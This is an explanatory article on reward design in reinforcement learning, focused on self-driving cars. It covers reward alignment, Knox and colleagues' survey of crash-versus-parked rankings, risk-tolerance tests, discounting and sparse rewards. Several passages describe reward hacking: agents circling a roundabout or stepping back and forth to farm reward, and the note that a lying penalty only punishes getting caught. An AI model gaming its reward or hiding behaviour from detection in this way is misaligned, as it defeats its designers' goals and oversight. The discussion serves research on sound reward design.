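# Reward design in applied reinforcement learning: matching the designer's goal and signalling progress

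## What a reward function does and what makes one good

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number assigned to each step the agent takes, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. The rule that assigns these numbers is called the reward function, and reward design is the work of choosing it. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play board games, fly stratospheric balloons and control robots.

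The designer of a car that must drive its passengers to an address wants the trip to be quick, comfortable, cheap and safe. The designer cannot give these goals to the learning algorithm as they stand, because the algorithm accepts only numbers.

### The learning loop

The agent interacts with its surroundings, called the environment, in steps. At step t the environment is in some state sₜ, which for the car includes its position and speed, the nearby traffic and the remaining route. The agent chooses an action aₜ, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance because other drivers are unpredictable. The reward function computes a number rₜ from the old state, the action and the new state. This cycle repeats until the drive ends. Textbooks call this arrangement a Markov decision process.

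A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each situation. It is often a neural network, and it often assigns probabilities to several actions instead of always picking the same one, so that the agent sometimes tries something new (exploration). One complete run of states and actions, here a single drive from start to finish, is a trajectory, τ. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way:

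G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 1 they count in full. At γ = 0.99, with one decision a second, a reward at the end of a ten-minute drive counts about 0.25% as much as the same reward at the start, so choosing γ is part of defining the goal.

The same policy will produce different drives on different days. Its expected return, J(π), is the average of G(τ) over all the trajectories it might produce, weighted by their probability. Nobody can observe J(π) directly, but the mean return over many drives estimates it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes many learning algorithms as a loop that estimates the expected return of the current policy, then uses the estimate to pick a better one. The designer's wishes enter this loop only through the reward.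 The algorithm therefore treats two policies with the same expected return as equally good, even if passengers would find one of them unacceptable.

### The designer's goal and the written reward

The true performance metric is the score the designer would give a trajectory if they could state exactly what they want. The designed reward is the function the designer writes down and uses for training. The two can be the same in a board game, where the rules define winning, but they almost never are in driving. Knox and colleagues list attributes that matter in driving, including progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and the climate. Measuring each of these and combining them into one number is hard.

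Lewis and colleagues formalized the distinction in 2010, and *MLREF* (2026), a paper on writing rewards with language models, restates their version. A reward design problem consists of an environment, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm, and a fitness function F that scores finished policies. Training on a candidate R yields a policy π_R, and the designer looks for the R whose π_R scores highest on F. Training itself does not use F. Because the learning algorithm is part of the problem, a reward that works for one learner may fail for another that has less time or explores less.

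Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write in section 17.4 of *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, that an application's success depends on how well the reward expresses the designer's goal and how well it registers progress towards that goal. The first property, alignment, is the degree to which the designed reward ranks behaviour as the designer does. The second, informativeness, is the degree to which the reward helps the current learner tell better actions from worse ones, and so learn quickly. In the doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) combines the two by asking how to specify a reward so that the agent learns efficiently and behaves as people intend.

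The two properties are independent. Two simple rewards for the car, with γ = 1, illustrate this. The first gives +1 on safe arrival and 0 otherwise, and the second gives +1 for each metre driven.

| Drive | Designer's order | Return, +1 on safe arrival | Return, +1 per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct 8 km route, smooth, 15 minutes | 1st | 1 | 8,000 |
| Same route, harsh braking, 14 minutes | 2nd | 1 | 8,000 |
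| Stays parked | 3rd | 0 | 0 |
| Circles a roundabout for an hour at 30 km/h | 4th | 0 | 30,000 |
| Collides after 6 km | 5th | 0 | 6,000 |

The arrival reward never ranks a worse drive above a better one, though it scores some of them equally, such as the smooth trip and the harsh one. Its expected return is the probability of arriving safely. That makes it nearly aligned, but it scores a collision the same as staying parked, so a policy that maximised it would set off even if the chance of a crash were 99 per cent. It also gives an untrained car almost nothing to learn from. Suppose the route has twenty junctions with three exits each and the car picks exits at random. It will find the route about once in 3.5 billion attempts, before counting any steering errors. On every other attempt the return is zero, so the algorithm has no basis for favouring one action over another. Researchers call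 a reward like this sparse.

The metre reward is dense, meaning that it gives graded feedback at most steps. Within seconds the car gets more reward for using the throttle than the brake, and since a crash ends the reward, it also gets more by staying on the road. The car would probably learn to drive quite soon. It would then learn never to arrive, because arriving also ends the reward, and the hour on the roundabout yields nearly four times as much as the direct trip. This is reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high designed reward while failing the designer's goal.

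Reward functions that lead to the same optimal policy can also differ in how informative they are. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) starts from the fact that some of these functions produce faster learning than others. A designer who has checked only that a reward leads to the right optimal policy therefore still needs to consider how quickly an agent can learn from it.

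### What the textbooks advise

Most of the theory takes the reward as given, because an algorithm that maximises any reward function is more useful than one built for a single task, and because researchers can compare algorithms fairly only if everyone trains on the same reward. As Roy observes, most research therefore reports results on established benchmarks that already include a reward, and many researchers have never had to specify one. Someone building a real application has no such benchmark, and their choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds.

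Sutton and Barto's best-known advice on reward design is that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved and leave the agent to find out how. In their chess example, a program should earn reward for winning but not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre, since it might otherwise find a way to take pieces while losing the game. Knowledge about good play belongs in the agent's initial policy or initial value function (its estimate of the return to expect from each state). Knox and colleagues find nearly the same rule in Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence. For the car, the reward would depend on the trip's duration, jolts, fuel use and any collisions, with no bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane.

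Knox and colleagues also complain that Sutton and Barto give only four paragraphs to reward design where no performance metric is known. The count is fair for that case, but the book does have a section of just over three pages on designing reward signals, much of it practical. The section describes the usual method as informal trial and error, in which the designer adjusts the reward and tries again if the agent learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing. It warns that well-meant rewards for subgoals can leave the overall goal unachieved. One remedy it offers for sparse reward is to start with an easier reward and gradually change it towards the real one, as animal trainers do.

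The same section also qualifies the chess rule. Because a learner has limited time, information and computing power, an agent that pursues a different goal from its designer's can end up closer to what the designer wanted. Sutton and Barto compare this to taste. Animals cannot sense the nutritional value of most food, so they evolved to like certain flavours, which works well enough in the environment where they evolved.

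One of the book's case studies shows this limit. Reddy and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated glider to gain height in rising air, in episodes of two and a half minutes with a decision every second. Their first reward followed the "what" rule: it was the altitude gained, given at the end of the episode, with a large penalty for touching the ground. The glider failed to learn from it. The reward that worked best was given at every step and combined the vertical speed of the wind with its vertical acceleration. With this reward, the glider learned to spiral upwards within a few hundred episodes. The goal was height, and in this case rising air was a reliable enough sign that the glider would gain it. The metre reward fails for the car because distance covered is a much less reliable sign of a good trip.

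### Is reward design the bottleneck?

Several researchers hold that the difficulty of writing rewards is a main reason, perhaps the main one, why reinforcement learning has spread more slowly in practice than its results in games would suggest. An early statement of this view, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), named the lack of suitable reward functions as one obstacle to real-world use, and traced this lack partly to users understanding their own objective only implicitly. More recent statements are stronger. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, calls the reward function the most critical and most difficult design choice in any application.

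*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019), the most often cited source on the subject, lists nine challenges that separate research from deployment. One is a reward that is unspecified, has several objectives or must take account of risk. The others are learning from the logs of an earlier controller, learning from few samples, large and continuous state and action spaces, safety constraints, incomplete observation, explainability, real-time operation and delays. Counting reward as one challenge in nine slightly understates its role, because safety constraints are also part of what the designer wants, and the delays include delays in the reward.

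Reward is hard to design, in the experience of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, because product owners often have no clear idea of what they want to optimise. A team trains an agent on one metric, then discovers others it has to maintain. As a result, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write, much of the work of deployment goes into formulating the reward. For the car, the team might reward short trips, find that passengers get carsick, and only then realise that comfort had been part of the goal.

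In a longer follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained two strong algorithms on four simulated bodies: a cart with a pole, a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. The reward was (1 − α) times the ordinary task reward plus α times the number of safety constraints satisfied at that step. As α rose, the agents soon began to satisfy the constraints, but too much weight on them quickly degraded performance on the task itself. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call this mixture naive and offer it as an illustration. Both parts of the reward were known exactly and easy to measure, but someone still had to choose α. The paper recommends reporting each part separately when evaluating a policy, so that the people responsible can see which compromise they are getting.

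In the December 2025 essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that reward functions get too little attention. Byrnes thinks that future general-purpose AI may consist of reinforcement learning agents. The reward function is a tiny part of such an agent's code but has an enormous influence on what the agent does. For example, if the sign of the reward is reversed in a program that learns board games, the program becomes very good at losing. Yet Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Byrnes sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers study how the brain learns from its innate rewards much more than the rewards themselves.

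To show why the problem is hard, Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. They are identical as reward functions, because the penalty can apply only when something detects the lie. A companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, extends the point to nearly every reward function in the literature, because they depend only on behaviour visible from outside. Byrnes wants a research field to look for other kinds of reward function, partly by studying how the brain's reward system produces compassion and norm-following.

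The remark about textbooks is roughly right, but teaching has started to change. *Reward Learning*, Van Roy's (2025) Stanford lecture notes, opens with King Midas and the danger of misspecified reward. *Rewards*, a self-described short chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, covers the scale and frequency of rewards and how they can be exploited, and ends with design guidelines. The number of pages is weak evidence of a bottleneck, since authors may give a subject little space because they neglect it or because they have few general results to report.

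On the rival view, exploration, simulators or computing power usually limits a project before the reward function does. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, who made much of the case for this view in a 2019 paper, note that algorithms can already reach superhuman performance on systems that engineers can simulate properly. But many real systems have no good simulator, and for some, such as the cooling plant of a data centre, building one is extremely difficult. Even with a perfect reward function, the agent must then learn on the real equipment, where every exploratory action has some downside and a single step may last from an hour to several months. Engineers also cannot run thousands of copies of the system in parallel, which is how much of the research turns computing power into experience.

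Learning to drive is another example that supports the rival view. Byrnes contrasts a person, who needs about 30 hours of practice, with self-driving projects that took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. A commenter on the essay replied that most of this gap has nothing to do with reward, because human learners bring evolved senses and years of everyday experience to roads that engineers have spent a century redesigning for human drivers. Byrnes did not disagree, but answered that a quite simple reward function would be enough to produce an extremely capable system with the wrong goals. The bottleneck in the essay is therefore getting the goals right, while the 2019 list concerns getting a system to work at all.

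The two views are also hard to separate in practice, because the same failure can often be described as a problem with the reward or with something else. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the quality of the learning signal limits practical success, but it also lists exploration, learned models of the environment and imitation as ways to address the same difficulties. If a car never earns its +1 for arriving, we can blame an uninformative reward or poor exploration. Sutton and Barto make a similar point about sparse rewards in general, attributing the trouble partly to the reward and partly to a policy that keeps the agent away from rewarding states. Even Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), who call reward specification a key challenge in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, take up the problem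 because learning a reward from human preferences usually requires repeated training and new trajectories, which can be too expensive or too dangerous to collect.

More experience can sometimes make up for an uninformative reward. With a good simulator and enough computing power, the car might eventually stumble on its destination, and the engineers would then say that compute had been the constraint. More training does not fix a misaligned reward in this way. With the metre reward, it only makes the car better at going round the roundabout. Neither Byrnes nor Dulac-Arnold and colleagues count how often real projects fail for each reason.

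## Checking that a reward ranks behaviour as its designer would

A designer can seldom put an exact score on a drive, but can often say which of two drives is better. Such judgements are enough to test a reward's alignment. If the reward is aligned, then for any two trajectories A and B,

A is worse than B exactly when G(A) < G(B),

where G is the return. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use essentially this definition: a human-aligned reward function adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories.

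The words "exactly when" mean that a reward fails if it reverses the designer's ranking of two behaviours, or if it scores them equally when the designer prefers one. The reward of +1 for safe arrival therefore fails, because it gives a collision the same score as staying parked.

The size of a return matters only in comparison with other returns. Knox points out in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that a designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number without changing which policies are best. Adding the same number to the reward at every step is safe only if all trajectories from a given state last equally long. Drives vary in duration, so an extra point per second would favour slow routes.

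A reward is flawed if it ranks even one pair of trajectories in the wrong order, and the flaw is serious if people strongly prefer the trajectory with the lower return. Correctly ordered pairs prove much less, and a handful may not even predict how training will turn out. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on rewards for a racing game, tested whether a reward's agreement with a set of preferences predicted which trained drivers would be preferred. The prediction became reliable only once the set was large enough. The full set held 400 comparisons, while the main experiments collected 10 per round for at most four rounds. The paper measured agreement using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a graded score that *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) develops into a tool for designers.

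### A crash compared with a parked car

The test is most useful on a pair of behaviours that everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues chose a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. They presume that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. A reward can easily rank the two the other way. If the car earns +1 for each of the four stretches of road it covers before the crash and −1 for crashing, the drive returns +3 and the parked car returns 0.

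To see how common the mistake was, Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, published between 2017 and 2020. These included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues that focus more on driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for close study and reconstructed the whole learning problem in each: the reward, the time step, the discount factor and the conditions that end a run. For nine of the ten, they had to ask the authors for missing details.

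Knox and colleagues could test nine of the ten rewards, since a collision appears to be impossible in the remaining task. Seven of the nine gave a higher return to the crash than to the parked car. They did not calculate returns for the nine papers they studied less closely, but after reading those rewards, they expected a similar proportion to fail.

The seven rewards fail in different ways. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017) published one of them with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gave one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for a collision that did the maximum damage, the same amount the car earned by advancing a fiftieth of a millimetre. Toromanoff and colleagues (2020) gave up to one point for every tenth of a second at the right speed and deducted one point for a crash, so a crash cancelled out a tenth of a second of good driving. Wang and colleagues (2020) set a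 larger penalty of 50 points, but their reward also penalised the car for driving below its target speed. On the survey's assumptions, a car that stayed parked until the six-minute time limit lost about 6,000 points this way, far more than it could lose in a collision.

The table gives the estimated returns for these three rewards and for the two that ordered the pair correctly, the rewards used by Isele and colleagues (2018) and Cai and colleagues (2019).

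| Reward | Crash halfway | Stays parked | Arrives safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Wang and colleagues | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The estimates rely on assumed route lengths and speeds, often a 1 km route, because the papers did not always report them. Knox and colleagues invite readers to try other assumptions and expect the qualitative results to hold. The result for the CARLA reward clearly does, since the crash ranks higher on a route of any realistic length. One of the seven failures is less troubling because Jaritz and colleagues (2018) wrote their reward for a racing video game, where the safety standards of public roads don't apply, and excluding it leaves six failures among eight rewards.

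All nine rewards did give safe arrival a higher return than the crash, because a car that crashes stops collecting reward. A car that could drive perfectly would therefore arrive safely. The wrong ordering matters when the car cannot drive perfectly and must choose between driving badly and not driving, for example in fog. It also matters to a researcher who compares partly trained policies by their returns.

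### Testing how much risk is acceptable

A reward can order the three outcomes correctly and still favour a dangerous policy. In an example from Knox, safe arrival returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50, which is the right order. But a policy that arrives safely on 90 per cent of trips and crashes on the other 10 per cent has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks this policy above parking, although few passengers would accept that risk. For this reason, Knox requires a perfectly aligned reward to match people's ordering of gambles as well as of single trajectories.

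Utility theory supplies a test for this. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, there is some probability p at which a rational person would be indifferent between having B for certain and taking a gamble that yields C with probability p and A otherwise. For a reward function, that probability solves

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A).

In Knox's example, 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p is 5/6. Driving has the higher expected return as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. The designer then asks whether people would choose the same threshold.

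The method also works for other tasks. Knox and colleagues suggest that B be an outcome the agent can guarantee, often by doing nothing, that C be the good result of taking a risk, and that A be the bad result. Their second example is a video game in which the player can finish the level at once, or stay to collect more points and risk running out of time.

For the car, the calculation turns a collision penalty into a crash rate. Suppose that the reward is 1 point per kilometre, the trip is 10 km long and a crash costs C points. Safe arrival returns 10, a crash halfway returns 5 − C, and parking returns 0. The indifference equation is

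0 = 10p + (1 − p)(5 − C),

which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = (C − 5)/10. This ratio is the number of completed trips for each crash. Every completed trip adds 10 km and the trip that ends in a crash adds 5 km, so the distance driven per crash is

10 × (C − 5)/10 + 5 = C kilometres.

The length of the trip and the place of the crash cancel out. If the car crashes once every C kilometres, over that distance it earns C points for progress and loses C points for the crash, so it does no better than if it had stayed parked. With a penalty of 100, the car breaks even at one crash per 100 km, and at any lower crash rate it earns more by driving. That penalty may look severe next to a reward of 1, and it easily passes the ordering test, which on this trip requires only that C be more than 5.

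The break-even rate also depends on how the reward scores a car that stays parked. Suppose the designer deducts 10 points whenever the car refuses a trip, to stop it from sitting still. With the collision penalty C still at 100, the break-even distance falls from 100 km to 47.5 km per crash.

These numbers can be compared with human crash rates. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2017), in *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths*, divided the number of drivers in police-reported crashes in the United States in 2014 and 2015 by the distance driven. Drivers aged 16–17 had 1,432 crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 112,000 km. For a drunk driver of that age, Knox and colleagues multiplied the risk by 37, the estimated effect of a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more.

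| Driver or reward | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|
| Break-even under Isele and colleagues' reward | 0.11 |
| Break-even under Cai and colleagues' reward | 1.02 |
| Break-even at 1 point per km and a penalty of 100 | 100 |
| Drunk US driver aged 16–17 (rough estimate) | 3,000 |
| US drivers aged 16–17 | 112,000 |
| US drivers aged 50–59 | 511,000 |

American law forbids drunk driving but allows 16-year-olds to drive. Knox and colleagues use the collision rates of these two groups as very rough bounds on the risk that society accepts. If a reward gives 1 point per kilometre driven, these bounds put the collision penalty between 3,000 and 112,000 points.

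None of the nine rewards in the survey came near this range. Seven had already failed by ranking the crash above the parked car. Cai and colleagues' reward was the stricter of the remaining two. Knox and colleagues calculate that under it a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager and still earn more by driving than by parking, but the crash statistics give a figure nearer 3,000. Knox and colleagues' appendix also misprints the return for the crash under this reward as −515.71. The formula gives −2,342, and the published break-even distance of 1.02 km follows from that value.

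The comparison with human drivers is loose, partly because the human figures leave out crashes not reported to the police. The tasks also differ from ordinary driving. Cai and colleagues' simulated car moved through crowds at about 5 km/h on trips of about 40 metres, and Isele and colleagues' car only had to cross an intersection, one of the riskier parts of a drive. Measuring distance per crash makes these tasks look worse than ordinary driving. Counting crashes per trip avoids this problem, but the results are still alarming. The break-even point is about one crash in 26 trips for Cai and colleagues' reward and one in six for Isele and colleagues'.

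Cai and colleagues' result also depends on how long the parked car waits. Their reward deducts one point per second, and the survey assumes a wait of 120 seconds. After 39 minutes, the parked car would have lost more points than the reward deducts for a crash, and the reward would fail the ordering test as well.

### Eight checks for a written reward

The ordering and indifference tests are two of eight "sanity checks" that Knox and colleagues propose. A designer can apply most of them before training anything.

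| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the goal stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| 2. Preference ordering | A worse trajectory has the higher return | 7 of 9 rewards |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The break-even risk is higher than people accept | 9 of 9 rewards |
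| 4. Learnable loopholes | Undesirable behaviour earns extra reward | One known case |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that people care about | 10 of 10 rewards |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tunes the reward until the agent performs well | 8 of 8 papers whose authors described their process |
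| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits reward terms, discount factor, time step or ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of checks 1 to 5 shows a flaw in the reward, while failing checks 6 to 8 is a warning. For instance, redundancy is often hard to avoid. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car, but the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers wear. An incomplete description matters because the other checks depend on the missing numbers. For example, a deduction of 0.1 per step adds up to 60 points a minute with steps of a tenth of a second, but only 3 points a minute with steps of two seconds.

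A loophole is a flaw in the reward that makes reward hacking possible. Knox and colleagues prefer the term "loophole" because they think "reward hacking" unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function. In Knox's example, an agent walks across a grid to a goal and earns +1 for each step towards it and 0 for any other step. The return is the number of steps taken towards the goal, so the agent can increase it indefinitely by repeatedly stepping away and coming back. Giving −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal closes the loophole, because the return is then the negative of the time taken. Knox recommends choosing rewards whose total has a similarly plain meaning.

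When an agent behaves oddly, the designer can check for a loophole in the reward by editing a recorded trajectory just enough to remove the odd behaviour and comparing the two returns. With the metre reward, cutting out the roundabout laps and letting the car continue to its destination lowers the return from 30,000 to about 8,000, so the reward itself encourages the circling.

Knox and colleagues saw no loophole this blatant in the driving papers. They suspect that the designers had found the worst ones by trial and error and adjusted the rewards to remove them. Subtler loopholes are harder to notice because they only limit performance. For example, Jaritz and colleagues reported that their racing car did not learn the best line through the bends because their reward included a term for staying near the middle of the track.

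The learning algorithm can also undo a sound reward. Some algorithms clip rewards, limiting them to a fixed range to keep learning stable. Knox's lecture gives the example of a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and +1, the two outcomes count equally, and driving breaks even with parking when half of all trips end in a crash. A designer who ran the indifference test on the reward as written would have found that they break even at one crash in a million trips.

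Missing attributes are harder to detect by watching an agent, because the designer has to notice what the reward leaves out. If a reward has no term for some outcome, it ranks trajectories as though that outcome did not matter. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that such an omission "implicitly expresses indifference". The metre reward, for example, has no term for comfort, so it ranks later braking higher if that saves even a little time or earns a little extra reward elsewhere, however uncomfortable it is for the passengers.

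All ten of the closely studied rewards lacked at least one of the attributes that Knox and colleagues consider necessary for driving. Most covered time, collisions and progress. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the count is a matter of judgement, because nobody has settled which attributes belong on the list or how to measure them. For example, Cai and colleagues penalised acceleration and time, which together arguably cover fuel, at least roughly. Knox and colleagues classed a missing attribute as only a warning in their 2022 preprint, but as a flaw in the published version.

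A designer who cannot list every attribute might penalise the agent for its overall impact on its surroundings, as Amodei and colleagues propose. Knox and colleagues caution that this penalty shares some of the problems of shaping, because it guides behaviour without measuring the outcomes people want.

A reward can also include an attribute but measure it badly, and comparing gambles helps to reveal this. Suppose the car earns reward in proportion to the share of the route it completes. One taxi service always drops passengers halfway. Another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both complete half the route on average, so they have the same expected return, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels.

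*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later survey, suggests that these problems persisted after the period Knox and colleagues studied. It sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules, and found that designers often formulated them inadequately and ignored the driving context. It called for a framework for validating rewards.

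### How discounting changes the ranking

Knox and colleagues calculated all their returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers in the survey discounted future rewards during training. Discounting can change the order of trajectories even if the designer has chosen every reward correctly. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or 2 points one step later. With a discount factor of γ, the later reward is worth 2γ, so the agent should wait if γ is above 0.5 and take the single point if it is below.

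In driving, the discount mostly hides distant harm. At γ = 0.99, a crash 300 steps ahead counts for 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, of its full penalty. Simulated cars often make ten decisions a second, so 300 steps is half a minute. Knox advises designers to work out how long a reward takes to shrink to a tenth of its value. At ten steps a second, it takes 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at γ = 0.99 and nearly four minutes at γ = 0.999.

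Discounting can reverse the result of the ordering test. Under the reward of 1 point per kilometre with a penalty of 100 for crashing, a car that drives at 36 km/h for 700 metres and then crashes has an undiscounted return of 0.7 − 100 = −99.3, below the parked car's 0. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the progress adds 0.100 to the return and the crash, 700 steps away, subtracts 0.088. The discounted return is slightly positive, so the drive ranks above staying parked.

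The car will still brake for an obstacle in front of it, because five seconds before the impact the penalty counts at about 60 per cent of its full value, which is plenty. The distortion affects choices whose consequences arrive minutes later, such as whether to set out on an icy road.

Moving γ closer to 1 lengthens the horizon but does not always restore the right order of policies. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) gives a small example in which the policy with the best discounted return has the worst total return, however close γ is to 1. The paper calls this the objective misalignment problem.

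Knox distinguishes two discount factors that researchers often confuse. The first is part of the problem and determines how to score a finished policy. The second is a setting of the learning algorithm, where a value below 1 makes learning more stable but means the algorithm optimises something further from the task. Knox recommends setting the problem's discount factor to 1 for any task that ends, such as a car journey, because people do not discount outcomes exponentially. Tasks that never end generally need a discount factor below 1 to keep the return finite.

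Some designers have also removed the discount from the algorithm. *MILER* (2026), a driving system for unstructured environments, trains with γ = 1 to prevent hasty driving. Later rewards then count in full, so the car loses no reward by driving more slowly. The designers accept that this makes training harder.

### The learner that never moves

The main objection to realistic collision penalties is that they may stop a car from learning to drive at all. Suppose that the penalty is 3,000 points, the bottom of the range based on human crash rates, and that an untrained car crashes about once per kilometre. The car then gains 1 point and loses about 3,000 for each kilometre it drives. Staying parked is the best choice for a car this unskilled, so the algorithm will train it to do that. A parked car gathers no experience of driving, so it never becomes good enough to score better by driving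 than by staying parked. On this argument, the designer has to set a lower penalty for the car to learn anything.

Designers of recent systems guard against this danger. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) warns that collision penalties can make the value function too pessimistic, and recommends enough exploration, especially early in training, for agents to encounter positive rewards too. Minimising energy use can also cause the problem. In *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), simulated pedestrians learned to walk and then had to minimise the energy they used, and some ended up standing still. To keep what the pedestrians had learned, the designers needed either an extra reward term for progress or a discount factor of 1.

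Knox and colleagues accept that a learner can get stuck in this way and suggest two remedies. The designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, so that some trips are worth making even under the full penalty. Or the designer can set the true penalty in advance, start training with a smaller one, and raise it gradually to the true value as the car improves.

Knox and colleagues also argue that permanently reducing the penalty does not solve the problem. How small the penalty must be to keep a car moving depends on how well the car drives. A penalty that suits a beginner is too weak once the car drives competently, so the designer would have to keep changing it. The true reward describes the task, which stays the same as the policy improves. They therefore treat the reduced penalty as temporary shaping. Once the designer has phased it out, the best policies are again those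 that are best under the true reward.

*MILER* starts training with milder penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving, and tolerates a less precise stop at the goal. It raises the penalties linearly to their full values over the first 2 per cent of training. The stated purpose is to let the car explore quickly without settling on staying still, which may look like the safest policy. *CORAL* (2026), a system for urban driving, changes its reward weights between training stages and phases in its penalty for running red lights from the second stage.

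Raising a penalty gradually helps only if it ends at the right value. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre, a crash penalty that climbs slowly to 100 still lets it break even at one crash per 100 km. The designer therefore needs to run the ordering and indifference tests on the final weights. Some newer rewards, such as the one in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), make the penalty depend on speed, which complicates the calculation.

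Another way to avoid discouraging the car from driving early in training is to end the run after a crash with no explicit penalty, so that the car loses only the reward it could still have earned. *Building reliable sim driving agents* notes that this implicit penalty cannot make the value function too pessimistic. But it also doesn't let the designer set how safe the car must be for driving to rank above staying parked. At 1 point per kilometre, a car that crashes halfway through a 10 km trip keeps its 5 points and still outranks the parked car.

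Knox and colleagues argued for their reply but did not test it with an experiment. They left it to future work to show that an agent can learn from a reward that passes the shaping, ordering and risk checks. The short ramp in *MILER* suggests that a car may need leniency only briefly, though how long will depend on how severe the final penalty is.

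## How a reward tells a learner that it is making progress

An untrained self-driving car learns almost nothing from a reward of +1 for arriving safely, because nearly all of its drives score zero. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much a reward helps a learner.

### Before the first success

Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, shows why learning stalls. The agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the return to expect after taking that action. After every step, it moves this number part of the way towards

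r + γ max Q(s′, ·),

the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. If the table starts at zero and the reward is zero, this target is zero as well and nothing changes. All actions keep the same estimate until the agent first reaches the goal, so until then it can only choose at random. Even the first success changes just one entry, the one for the last action before the goal. The entry before it changes the next time the agent passes that way, and the information spreads backwards one step at a time.

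The length of the wait depends on the task. Suppose a corridor is 20 steps long, with a wall at the start and the goal at the end. The agent steps forward or back with equal probability, except at the wall, where it can only step forward. Let dₖ be the average number of steps it needs to get from position k to position k + 1. At the wall, d₀ = 1. Anywhere else, the agent takes one step, and half the time that step leads back to k − 1, so that it has to return to k and try again:

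dₖ = 1 + ½(dₖ₋₁ + dₖ), which gives dₖ = dₖ₋₁ + 2.

The stages take 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 39 steps, which add up to 20² = 400. If the agent can also waste a step by walking into the wall, the total is 420.

In a second task, the agent has to make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and any wrong choice sends it back to the start. Let Eₖ be the average number of random steps it needs to make k correct choices in a row. To make one more, it first has to make k, then take another step, and half the time that step sends it back to begin again:

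Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ + 1 + ½Eₖ₊₁, which gives Eₖ₊₁ = 2Eₖ + 2.

Since E₀ = 0, the next values are 2, 6 and 14, and in general Eₙ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. For 20 choices, this gives 2²¹ − 2, or about 2.1 million steps.

| Length of task | Average steps, corridor | Average steps, back to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 62 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 400 | 2,097,150 |
| 30 | 900 | 2,147,483,646 |

At ten steps a second, an agent would reach the end of the 20-step corridor in 40 seconds, but it would need 58 hours to finish the task with 20 choices and nearly seven years to finish one with 30. Driving is like the second task because a crash ends the run and the next run starts from the beginning.

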